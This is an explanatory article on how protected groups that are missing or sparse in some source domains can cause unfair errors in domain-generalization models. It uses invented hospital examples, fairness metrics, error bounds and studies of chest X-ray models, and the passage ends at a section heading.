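# Fairness risks when protected groups are missing from some training domains of domain-generalization systems

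## Domains, protected groups and the gaps between them

In domain generalization, a branch of machine learning, developers train a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or types of camera, so that it will work on data from new sources. Each source is a *domain* with its own data distribution. Two hospitals, for example, differ in their scanners, patients and recording habits. The domains that supply the training data are *source domains*, and a new domain where the model is used after training is a *target domain*.

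The people in the data also differ from source to source, which raises a question of fairness. A *protected group* consists of people who share an attribute, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is restricted by law or widely considered wrong. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used datasets in which the share of Black patients ranged from 6% to 72%. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large public collections of chest X-rays, have almost the same share of scans from White patients (78% and 77%), but *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports that Asian patients account for 15% of scans in CheXpert and 4% in MIMIC-CXR, and Black patients for 7% and 19%. When a group is common at one hospital, rare at another and absent from a third, a model trained on data from all three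 may perform badly for that group at a fourth, and its average accuracy may not reveal the problem.

### Three invented hospitals

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a model that predicts from a scan whether a patient has a certain disease. Three hospitals supply the training data. Patients with the disease are positives, and the rest are negatives.

| Hospital | Group 1 negatives | Group 1 positives | Group 2 negatives | Group 2 positives | All patients |
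|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 6,000 |
| B | 4,500 | 500 | 95 | 5 | 5,100 |
| C | 1,800 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Total | 10,300 | 1,700 | 895 | 205 | 13,100 |

A *cell* is one combination of domain, group and class, where the class is the label the model has to predict. Three hospitals, two groups and two classes make twelve cells.

Nearly all the training data about the disease in group 2 come from hospital A. Across the three hospitals, group 2 has 1,100 of the 13,100 patients (8.4%) and 205 positives, which might be enough to learn from, but 200 of those positives are from hospital A. That hospital has its own scanners, and the disease is more common there, affecting 20% of patients in both groups, compared with about 10% at the other two hospitals.

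### Average error and the search for invariance

The ordinary way to train on such data is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM): pool everything, ignore which hospital each patient came from, and pick the model with the lowest average error. For $n$ patients with scans $x_i$ and true labels $y_i$, and a loss function $\ell$ that puts a number on each mistake, ERM looks for the model $f$ that minimizes

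$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $n$ is 13,100 and every patient has the same weight. If the loss counts mistakes, misclassifying all five of hospital B's group 2 positives adds 0.04 percentage points to a model's average error. Misclassifying every group 2 positive at all three hospitals would add 1.6 points.

Domain generalization starts from the worry that a model's low average error at hospitals A, B and C is poor evidence of how it will perform at some hospital D. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) defines the task formally. The developer has several training datasets, each from its own distribution, and no data from the test domain, not even unlabelled scans. (If the developer had unlabelled scans from D, the task would be *domain adaptation*.) Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that because the developer knows nothing about D, any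 method has to assume that something stays the same across the training and test domains, and build that assumption into the model.

Many methods look for what stays the same across domains in the model's internal features. A neural network first turns a scan $x$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(x)$, and then classifies the patient from those numbers. An *invariant representation* is a $\phi$ whose distribution is the same at every source domain, so that nobody could tell from $\phi(x)$ which hospital a scan came from. A method can require this overall, so that $P(\phi(X)\mid D=d)$ is the same for every source domain $d$, or separately within each class, so that $P(\phi(X)\mid Y=y, D=d)$ does not change with $d$, or within each group. The aim is to remove *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the training data but not in new domains, such as a scanner's signature. Matching within a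 class or group requires examples of it in at least two domains, and hospital C has no examples of group 2 to match with those from other hospitals.

It is unclear how much invariance improves accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and found that carefully tuned ERM performed about as well as the specialized methods of the time. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with 7,402 networks that combine inputs such as video and sound. They concluded that recent methods gain only marginally over ERM, but their results are more mixed. The best method beat ERM by only 66.6% to 65.6% in judging sentiment, but by 78.2% to 69.9% in diagnosing motor faults, and no method was always best. ERM is still clearly a serious baseline. All of these figures are averages without a breakdown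 by protected group, so they don't show which groups bear the errors.

### Four measures of fairness

Suppose the trained model is deployed at hospital D, also invented, where 1,000 patients from each group have a scan and 100 of them have the disease. The model flags 100 patients in each group as ill. Of those flagged, 90 in group 1 and 30 in group 2 have the disease. Let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the model flags a patient, $Y=1$ mean that the patient has the disease, and $G$ be the patient's group.

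*Demographic parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid G=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid G=2).$$

At hospital D the model flags 10% of both groups and passes. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) objected to the measure in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched. They added that this can happen without ill intent when the lender has little or no training data for one group, as is true of group 2 at most of the hospitals here.

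They proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, the true positive rate being the share of actual positives that the model flags:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1, G=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1, G=2).$$

Hospital D fails badly, with 90% for group 1 and 30% for group 2. In lending, the same condition would mean that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. *Equalized odds* adds the same demand for false positives, the healthy patients whom the model wrongly flags:

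$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, G=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y, G=2)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The model fails here too, because it wrongly flags 10 of 900 healthy patients in group 1 (1.1%) and 70 of 900 in group 2 (7.8%).

Equality has a cheap route, though. A model that flags nobody satisfies both conditions perfectly. Less crudely, the developer could degrade the model for group 1 until it too caught only 30% of the ill. This is *levelling down*: closing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. It is one reason to report a measure that looks at the level of performance as well as the difference. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy of the group on which the model does worst:

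$$\min_{g}\,P(\hat Y=Y\mid G=g).$$

The model is correct for 98% of group 1 and 86% of group 2, so its worst-group accuracy is 86% and its average is 92%.

The 86% accuracy looks good only because there are many healthy patients; the model misses 70 of the 100 ill patients in group 2. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by treating each combination of attribute and label as a separate group. Hospital D then has four groups, and the worst-group accuracy falls to 30%, the figure for group 2's ill patients. The paper also tested an ERM model on a large set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark. The model's average accuracy on test images was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, although it had fitted the training images of every group almost perfectly. The smallest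 group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Readers therefore need to know how a paper defines its groups to interpret a worst-group figure. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that when groups are defined by a demographic attribute alone, raising the worst group's accuracy is the same goal that the fairness literature calls minimax fairness.

### Four kinds of gap

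A *thin cell* has few training samples. Hospital B has only five positives from group 2, too few to learn from or measure on reliably. With five patients, a true positive rate can only change in steps of 20 points. No fixed number of samples makes a cell thin. Yang and colleagues list a version of CheXpert whose smallest combination of attribute and label has 506 of 167,093 training images, which is about 0.3% of the total but a hundred times the number of group 2 positives at hospital B.

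An *empty cell* has no samples. Both of group 2's cells at hospital C are empty. This differs in kind from a thin cell, because a developer can give five patients more weight but can't reweight patients who aren't there. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish *attribute imbalance*, where some attributes are rare in training, from *attribute generalization*, where an attribute is absent from the training data but appears later. They describe attribute generalization as harder. Group 2's case is milder than attribute generalization, because hospital A does have group 2 patients. Empty combinations also occur in standard benchmarks. In NICO++, an image dataset with 60 classes and six attributes, the largest combination has 811 training images and the smallest has none.

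In a starker example from medicine, researchers rushed in 2020 to build models that detect COVID-19 from chest images. According to the University of Cambridge's *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, the images without COVID-19 in several training sets came from children and the images with it came from adults, so those sets had no healthy adults and no infected children. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) examined 37 deep-learning papers in detail for *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, the review behind the Cambridge account. They found that 26 did not report the demographics of their data partitions, so outsiders often had no way to notice such gaps.

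A *domain-linked group* is a group whose training samples all, or nearly all, come from one source domain. Group 2 is an example, because hospital A supplies 91% of its patients and 98% of its positives. Whether a group is domain-linked depends on how its samples are distributed across the sources, and cannot be inferred from its size in the pool or its share of the target population. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, uses the term *demographic shift* for a change in group proportions between source and target, including the case in which a group has no source samples. If group 2 made up 8.4% of hospital D's patients, its share there would exactly match its share of the pooled training data, but it would still be domain-linked.

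The last kind of gap concerns the labels. Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla (2023), in *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes*, call a class *domain-linked* if it appears in only one source domain and *domain-shared* if it appears in several. They note that most methods assume every class is domain-shared. Dong and colleagues go further and formally define the task so that all source domains have the same set of classes. In the hospital example, all three hospitals have positives, so the positive class is domain-shared, and a developer who checked only the classes would find nothing wrong. A domain-linked class raises a fairness concern when it mainly concerns one group, for example when a disease appears only in the records of the clinic that serves one community.

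A competition to detect Chagas disease from electrical recordings of the heartbeat comes close to this. The disease is a parasitic infection, endemic mainly to Latin America, that can damage the heart. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, whose training data came from three collections. One, from Brazil, has 335,621 recordings, 1.92% of them positive. Another, also Brazilian, has 1,631 recordings, all positive. The third has 21,779 recordings from Germany, which the organizers assumed were all negative because the disease is not endemic in Europe. They had no blood tests to confirm this.

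If country is the domain, the positive class is domain-linked, and a model could do well in training by learning to tell Brazilian recordings from German ones. The same class counts as domain-shared if each collection is a domain, because it then appears in two of them. Defining domains by country is more informative here. The organizers' hidden test data were also Brazilian, so the competition's scores don't show how well an algorithm would classify a Bolivian patient in Berlin.

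A domain-linked group differs from a domain-linked class in what the model can learn from other groups. From group 1's 700 positives at hospitals B and C, the model may learn how the disease looks on other scanners, and this may carry over to group 2. If a disease appears in only one domain, no group has positives elsewhere for the model to learn from.

### From classes to people

Kaai and colleagues proposed FOND, a training method that transfers what a model learns from domain-shared classes to domain-linked ones. In a short passage on broader impacts, they observed that a class may be missing from some domains because protected attributes are unequally represented in the real world. They therefore urged care in deploying fairness-based domain generalization, since such systems "could make decisions that unfairly impact specific groups".

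Their experiments do not test fairness between groups of people. "Fairness" in their method means a similar error for two sets of classes, which can be things like giraffes and guitars. The three datasets hold pictures of subjects such as dogs, guitars, chairs and office supplies. Two of them include a class called "person", but the task there is to recognize that the picture contains a person, and the researchers do not report accuracy separately for different groups of people. They created the domain-linked classes by picking classes at random and keeping each in a single source domain.

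An older idea makes it seem easy to extend the argument from classes to people. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel argued in 2020 that fairness and domain generalization share a goal. As Khan (2020) explains in *Exchanging Lessons Between Algorithmic Fairness and Domain Generalization (Research Summary)*, their parallel treats group membership as a kind of domain. This works well enough when each group has its own data, but in the hospital example groups cut across domains, and the problem lies in particular combinations of group and domain.

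The results for missing classes may overstate or understate the harm to missing groups. They may overstate it because of the borrowing just described, since a positive in group 2 may look much like a positive in group 1, while a giraffe has no such stand-in. They may understate it because Kaai and colleagues chose at random which classes to remove from their domains, whereas real groups are missing from hospitals for reasons such as distance, cost or mistrust, which may also affect how ill those patients are when they arrive and how reliably doctors diagnose them. Measuring the size of the effect on people requires data on people.

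## Why missing data in one domain leads to worse decisions for a group

A gap in the training data can harm group 2 through at least four mechanisms. They have different causes, and fixing one can leave another in place or make it worse.

### Small cells make error rates unstable

Hospital B has five ill patients from group 2. Suppose that in the long run a model would catch 60% of such patients. The chance that it catches at least four of these five is 34%, so about one time in three a developer would record a true positive rate of 80% or more for a model that misses 40% of the ill. In general, if the real rate is $p$ and the developer tests the model on $n$ ill patients, the measured rate typically misses $p$ by about one standard error:

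$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If the real rate is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 18 percentage points with hospital B's five patients, 3 points with the 200 ill group 2 patients at hospital A, and 2 points with group 1's 500 at hospital B.

These figures assume that the model is tested on patients it did not train on, which in practice leaves fewer patients for each purpose. Kaai and colleagues, for example, trained on 80% of each source domain's data and used the other 20% to decide which version of a model to keep. The same split at hospital B would leave four of group 2's positives for training and one for checking, so the measured rate could only be 0% or 100%.

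Small numbers also make the learned rule unstable. Suppose the model has to learn how bright diseased tissue typically looks in group 2 on hospital B's scanner. An average over five patients has ten times the standard error of an average over 500, so another five patients could have produced quite a different rule. A threshold that is too high misses ill patients and one that is too low flags healthy ones. Since both are errors, the group with the noisier rule has more errors on average, even if the data isn't biased against it.

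A large network may memorize five patients or apply what it learned from everyone else, instead of learning a separate rule for them. Low training error on a small group is therefore weak evidence that the model works for that group, as Sagawa and colleagues found with their photograph model.

More patients would reduce this instability, and extra patients from hospital A would make group 2's overall error rate less uncertain, but they would not help with the next problem.

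### Signs of disease that hold at only one hospital

Imagine that hospital A's scanner exaggerates contrast, so that diseased tissue in group 2 looks unusually bright there. The tissue also has a coarse texture, which is visible on any scanner. A model could judge group 2's patients by either sign. (It needs no group label to treat them separately, because networks can recognize a patient's race from medical images, as Gichoya and colleagues found.)

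Suppose texture correctly classifies 950 of hospital A's 1,000 group 2 patients and all 100 at hospital B. Brightness correctly classifies 956 at hospital A. At hospital B, where nothing looks unusually bright, the brightness rule flags nobody, so it is right about the 95 healthy patients and wrong about the five ill ones. Brightness is correct for 1,051 patients in total and texture for 1,050, so ERM selects brightness. If hospital D's scanner also lacks the extra contrast, the model will miss all 100 of group 2's ill patients there.

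Both signs predict the disease at hospital A, and no amount of data from that hospital would show which one works elsewhere. Only the five ill patients at hospital B show this, and they have little influence because ERM weights all 13,100 patients equally. Doubling group 2's sample at hospital A in the same proportions would make the problem worse, because brightness's lead there would grow from six patients to twelve, while hospital B would still have only five ill patients to offset it.

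Group 1's ill patients at hospitals B and C can make up for the missing data if the disease has the same texture in both groups, so the risk is greatest for diseases that look different in the two groups.

A shortcut can also rely on the base rate, meaning how common the disease is. At hospital A, 20% of patients in both groups are ill. In the training data from other scanners, the rate is about 10% for group 1 and 5% for group 2. A model that can identify the scanner and the group can use these rates as starting probabilities. Suppose two patients at hospital D, one from each group, have equally suspicious scans, with findings 12 times as likely in an ill patient as in a healthy one. For the group 1 patient, the model multiplies starting odds of 1 to 9 by 12 and gets a 57% probability of disease. For the group 2 patient, it starts from 1 to 19 and gets 39%. The disease affects 10% of both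 groups at hospital D, so the correct probability is 57% for both patients. If the model flags everyone above 50%, it flags only the group 1 patient.

The 5% is imprecise because it comes from five ill patients among 100. A conventional 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%, so group 2's real rate at hospital B could easily be the same as group 1's. The instability of estimates from such a small sample contributes to the shortcut here.

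Some evidence suggests that ERM retains traces of the domain in its features. When Kaai and colleagues plotted an ERM model's features in two dimensions, images of the same class from different training domains formed separate clusters. Such plots can exaggerate clusters, though, and a model may retain traces of a domain without relying on them.

### Kaai's comparison of error bounds

The master's thesis *Addressing Data Scarcity in Domain Generalization for Computer Vision Applications* (Kaai, 2024) gives a theoretical account of why data from a single domain generalize badly. It compares two upper bounds, which are values that an error is guaranteed not to exceed.

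The comparison starts from a standard domain adaptation theorem that bounds the target error. The bound includes a divergence $d$, which measures how much two domains differ. Up to a constant factor, $d$ is the largest difference between the domains in how often any two classifiers from the family under consideration disagree.

Suppose a class has $m$ training samples across $K$ source domains, and domain $S_i$ supplies a share $\alpha_i$ of them. If the class is domain-linked, only the $\alpha_1 m$ samples from one domain, $S_1$, are available. Kaai's bound on the error at the target $T$ is then

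$$\epsilon_T(\hat f_l)\le \epsilon_T(f_T^*)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha_1 m}\right)+d\big(\hat\phi_l(S_1),\hat\phi_l(T)\big),$$

where $\hat f_l$ is the trained model, $\hat\phi_l$ its features and $f_T^*$ the best possible model for the target. For a domain-shared class the bound is

$$\epsilon_T(\hat f_s)\le \epsilon_T(f_T^*)+O\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,d\big(\hat\phi_s(S_i),\hat\phi_s(T)\big).$$

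The first term on the right is the same in both, but the second is larger for the domain-linked class because $\alpha_1 m$ is smaller than $m$.

The third term takes more argument. Ideally the developer would choose features that minimize the source error plus the divergence between source and target, but that requires data from the target. Kaai therefore substitutes the divergence among the sources:

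$$\tilde R(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,\epsilon_i(f)+\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\sum_{j=1}^{K}d\big(\phi(S_i),\phi(S_j)\big).$$

With several sources, minimizing this quantity favours features that look alike at all of them. With one source, the only divergence left is that of the domain from itself, which is zero whatever the features are, so it gives no guidance. Kaai concludes that it is reasonable to expect

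$$d\big(\hat\phi_l(S_1),\hat\phi_l(T)\big)\ge\sum_{i=1}^{K}\alpha_i\,d\big(\hat\phi_s(S_i),\hat\phi_s(T)\big),$$

which makes the domain-linked bound the higher of the two.

The argument carries over naturally from classes to groups, since a group contains both ill and healthy patients. Group 2 has 1,100 patients, 1,000 of them at hospital A, so the sample terms are of order 1/1,000 and 1/1,100, which are almost the same. Any harm to group 2 that the argument explains must therefore come almost entirely from the divergence term. The thesis assumes that extra domains bring extra samples, but a developer who spread a fixed number of patients over more hospitals would not reduce the sample term.

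The comparison does not amount to a proof. A higher upper bound does not imply a higher error, since errors guaranteed to be at most 40% and 30% could actually be 10% and 20%, respectively. Kaai also expects the last inequality to hold but does not derive it, and it can fail. If hospital D has the same scanner and the same kind of patients as hospital A, the divergence between the two is close to zero, and including hospitals B and C can only raise the average divergence. The system might then work well for group 2 at hospital D.

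Kaai also assumes that the *ideal joint error* is zero, meaning that a single model could classify both the source and the target without mistakes. The justification is that neural networks have very large capacity. But capacity does not help if two hospitals record the disease differently and give the same scan different labels. Even when a perfect model exists for the original scans, one may not exist for the features extracted from them.

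Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which each input is one number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are positive above −1/2, while target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are positive below 3/2. The rule "positive between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both domains. A feature map then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the features are perfectly invariant, but the positives are in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. A classifier that labels every source input correctly therefore labels every target input incorrectly. The ideal joint error rises from 0 to 1. Kaai's bounds measure divergence after this kind of transformation.

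The sample term has a problem too. The theorem, as the thesis itself reproduces it, has a square root:

$$2\sqrt{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_i^2}{\beta_i}\right)\frac{v\log(2m)-\log\delta}{2m}}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the weight that training gives to domain $i$, $\beta_i$ is that domain's share of the samples, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Kaai shortens this term to $O(1/m)$. Ignoring the logarithm, a hundred times as many samples would cut Kaai's term by a factor of 100 but the theorem's by only 10. A rate close to $1/m$ can hold when some model makes no errors, as a zero joint error implies, but Kaai does not make that argument.

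More samples help at either rate, so the direction of the comparison doesn't change. However, the guarantee is uninformative at realistic sizes, because an error rate can't exceed 1 and the square-root term alone can be larger than that. For group 2's 1,100 patients, the term is about 1.2 with weights equal to the sample shares, a 5% chance of failure and a VC dimension of only 100. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions.

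The comparison is therefore only an intuition. It fits Kaai's experiments, in which existing methods did much worse on domain-linked classes than on domain-shared ones. But a class confined to one domain also had fewer training images, so those experiments can't separate the effect of having fewer domains from the effect of having fewer images. A cleaner test would hold the number of images fixed and vary only the number of domains they come from.

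### What training for invariance can erase

Training for invariance is meant to remove shortcuts. One popular technique adds a second network, the *discriminator*, which tries to predict from the features $\phi(x)$ which hospital a scan came from. The main network learns to classify patients while making the discriminator's task as hard as possible:

$$\min_{\phi,\,c}\;\max_{k}\;\; L_{\text{class}}(c,\phi)-\gamma\,L_{\text{domain}}(k,\phi).$$

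Here $c$ classifies the patient, $k$ is the discriminator, each $L$ is the average loss on its task, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of invariance relative to classification.

This goes wrong for a domain-linked class. Suppose a second disease appears only at hospital A. Any scan that shows it must come from hospital A, so the features that identify the disease also identify the hospital. Training penalizes $\phi$ for keeping these features, and the more clearly they mark the disease, the more they help the discriminator. Kaai and colleagues describe this as a one-to-one correlation between class and domain. Strictly, it runs in only one direction, because hospital A also has patients without the disease, but one direction is enough to cause the penalty.

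The effect is similar but weaker for a domain-linked group. Hospital A supplies 46% of all patients but 91% of group 2. A scan from a group 2 patient therefore probably came from hospital A and could not have come from hospital C, so a discriminator can use group membership to help predict the hospital. Training then pushes the model to drop the features that distinguish group 2.

Whether losing the features that distinguish the groups does any harm depends on the disease. If the disease looks the same in both groups, the model loses nothing it needs, and some developers might prefer a model that cannot tell the groups apart. But a certain shadow might be a sign of disease in group 1 and normal in group 2. Without those features, the model has to treat the shadow the same way in everyone. Because group 1 has eleven times as many patients, the model will probably treat the shadow as a sign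 of disease and flag healthy people in group 2.

The penalty competes with the classification loss, so a small $\gamma$ may leave the useful features intact. There is little experimental evidence for the erasure. Kaai and colleagues argue for it but do not test it in isolation. In their comparison, a method that combines adversarial training with another technique averaged 37.4% accuracy on domain-linked classes, only slightly below ERM's 38.3%.

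### How much error invariance forces

Invariance can cause errors even when no class or group is confined to one hospital. If the features have the same distribution at two hospitals, the model will flag the same share of patients at both, even if the disease is more common at one of them.

Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, prove a lower bound on the resulting error. They measure the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

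$$D_{JS}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}.$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here with logarithms to base 2. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For $N$ source domains, a set $\mathcal Y$ of classes and features $Z$, their Theorem 2 reads

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_{S_i}+\epsilon_T\;\ge\;\frac{c}{4|\mathcal Y|N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(d_{JS}(P^Y_{S_i},P^Y_T)-d_{JS}(P^Z_{S_i},P^Z_T)\Big)^4.$$

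The bound applies when the labels differ between source and target at least as much as the features do. The constant $c$ is the smallest loss for a wrong answer, which is 1 if the loss counts mistakes. As the features become more alike, the second distance shrinks and the bound rises.

With one source, two classes and perfectly invariant features, the right-hand side reduces to $D_{JS}^2/8$, where $D_{JS}$ compares the labels alone. Take positive rates of 20% and 5%, which are group 2's rates at hospitals A and B. Their average is 12.5%, so

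$$D_{JS}=0.54356-\frac{0.72193+0.28640}{2}\approx 0.0394,$$

and the bound is $0.0394^2/8\approx 0.0002$. Invariance would force a combined error of at least two hundredths of a percentage point. If the labels do not overlap at all, because everyone in one domain is ill and everyone in the other is healthy, $D_{JS}$ is 1 and the bound is $1/8=0.125$.

When the rates are 20% and 5%, the bound is tiny because it raises a distance below 1 to the fourth power, so it doesn't show that invariance is nearly harmless. Zhao and colleagues proved an earlier bound for two classes that only squares the distance, and it gives about 0.02 for the same rates.

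Direct counting gives a much higher figure. Invariance makes the model flag the same share of patients, $q$, in both domains. The share flagged can differ from the share who are ill only through mistakes, so the error is at least $|q-0.20|$ in one domain and $|q-0.05|$ in the other. The two errors add up to at least 0.15 for any value of $q$.

| Positive rates in the two domains | Bound from Pham and colleagues | Bound from Zhao and colleagues | Direct count |
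|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 5% | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 20% and 0% | 0.0015 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |

A combined error of 0.15 is serious. If the model flags 20% of patients to suit the first domain, it flags 200 of every 1,000 patients in the second. Only 50 of those 1,000 are ill, so at least 150 of the flags are false alarms. If the model flags 5% to suit the second domain, it misses at least three quarters of the ill patients in the first.

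Theorem 2 is therefore almost no use for judging thin cells unless they are nearly empty. Even one empty cell is not enough to make the bound substantial, as the middle row shows. The bound becomes substantial when each domain lacks nearly all of what the other has, which is close to the case for the smaller Brazilian collection and the German one in the Chagas competition. The theorem does cover more situations than the simple count, including several classes and losses other than the number of mistakes.

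*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that pursue invariant features and low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. This criticism is fair for perfect invariance, but real training only approaches it, and moderate invariance may still help. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on handwritten and photographed digits, target accuracy rose at first, then fell as training continued.

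These bounds limit the total error in a domain and contain no term for groups. Group 2 makes up only 2% of hospital B's patients, so it could have far more than its share of the errors without affecting the bounds. Pham and colleagues respond by matching features within each class and group. This no longer forces equal shares of flagged patients, but it requires data for each combination of class and group being matched.

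### How average accuracy hides the damage

Developers usually train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best average accuracy on held-out data. Suppose the developer holds out 20% of the patients in every cell, 2,620 in all, and compares two versions.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1's ill patients caught | 306 of 340 | 299 of 340 |
| Group 2's ill patients caught | 12 of 41 | 35 of 41 |
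| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Total mistakes | 83 | 87 |
| Average accuracy | 96.8% | 96.7% |

Version 1 makes four fewer mistakes overall, but it misses 29 of group 2's 41 ill patients, whereas version 2 misses six. Selecting on average accuracy can therefore pick the version in which the underlying weakness is worst, although it doesn't cause that weakness. Kaai and colleagues point out that even the domain-generalization methods that allow for domain-linked classes are designed for overall accuracy. In their own experiments, they chose settings by accuracy on the domain-linked classes.

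A classifier can keep its accuracy in a new domain and still be unfair to a group. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) simulated flu diagnosis from a person's temperature, exposure risk and age group. The sites differed in how well they measured temperature and in their mix of ages. A standard classifier lost accuracy as the sites grew more different. A second classifier, which ignored the unreliable temperature measurement, kept its accuracy but violated equalized odds more than the standard one did. One of its two remaining inputs was age group, the attribute on which the study measured fairness.

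A developer who looked only at accuracy in the new sites would have chosen the less fair model. Training on the source site with a fairness constraint kept accuracy high and fairness violations low. This was a simulation with a known causal structure and no missing groups, so it supports only the general point that accuracy can carry over to a new site while fairness does not.

Reporting accuracy for each group would expose version 1 but might not expose a shortcut. Of group 2's 41 ill patients in the held-out data, 40 come from hospital A. A model that relied on the contrast of hospital A's scanner could detect all 40 and miss the one from hospital B, for a true positive rate of 98% in group 2. It could then miss every ill patient from the group at hospital D. Breaking the results down by hospital as well would give the developer only one ill patient from group 2 to check at hospital B and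 none at hospital C.

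## What studies have found when models meet new hospitals, places and populations

Studies of real patients and faces show that a model can treat groups almost equally on data from its training source but unequally on data from elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about groups missing from some training domains, because none of the studies below removes a group from some source domains, keeps it in others, and then measures how well the model works for that group in a new domain.

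### Fairness in Boston and elsewhere

For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, the Boston chest X-ray collection, and tested them on five collections from other places. Four of the five authors also wrote *Change is Hard*, the 2023 study of rare and absent groups.

Each network predicted the answer to one yes-or-no question about a scan: whether it showed fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or nothing abnormal. The researchers trained separate networks for each question and each of four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), using six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts.

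| Collection | Place | Images | Patients under 18 | Race recorded | Collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | none | yes | 3.4% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | none | yes | 8.7% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | 4.8% | no | 4.7% |
| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | 5.0% | no | 28.4% |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | 3.7% | no | 0.3% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | 21.8% | no | 0.7% |

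Yang and colleagues tested how well a patient's group can be predicted from a network's features. They froze the part of the network that turns a scan into features and trained a simple classifier, a logistic regression, to predict the group from those features alone. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

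Their fairness measure was the gap between two groups in how often the network misses illness. This is the false negative rate for the three conditions and the false positive rate for "no finding", where a false positive means the network labels an ill patient healthy.

In Boston the gaps reached 30 percentage points and were widest between age groups. Networks whose features revealed more about the group tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.82 for age on the "no finding" question and 0.59 for sex on collapsed lungs. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the networks used the information. Differences in disease rates between groups don't fully explain the gaps. When the researchers rebalanced the test images so that every combination of age and race had the same disease rate, some gaps shrank but significant ones remained.

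Networks that were more accurate in Boston were generally more accurate in the other collections too, whatever the task and attribute. Fairness was much less predictable. For effusion and age, the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98, so a developer could have picked a fair network using Boston data alone. For collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so networks that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Fairness at the training hospital was a poor or misleading guide for half of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, with five correlations negative and three positive but below 0.5.

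Of the five outside datasets, only CheXpert records race, so every finding about race at a new site comes from one other American hospital.

A change in fairness can be split into parts. If $e_g$ is the error rate of group $g$, then

$$e_1^{\text{new}}-e_2^{\text{new}}=\big(e_1^{\text{old}}-e_2^{\text{old}}\big)+\big(e_1^{\text{new}}-e_1^{\text{old}}\big)-\big(e_2^{\text{new}}-e_2^{\text{old}}\big).$$

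The gap between two groups' error rates at a new site equals the gap at the original site plus the difference in how much each group's error rate rose. Yang and colleagues tested a network trained on CheXpert on data from Boston. On CheXpert, it misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at nearly the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. This calculation shows which group's error rate rose more, but not why.

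### Choosing a model without data from the new site

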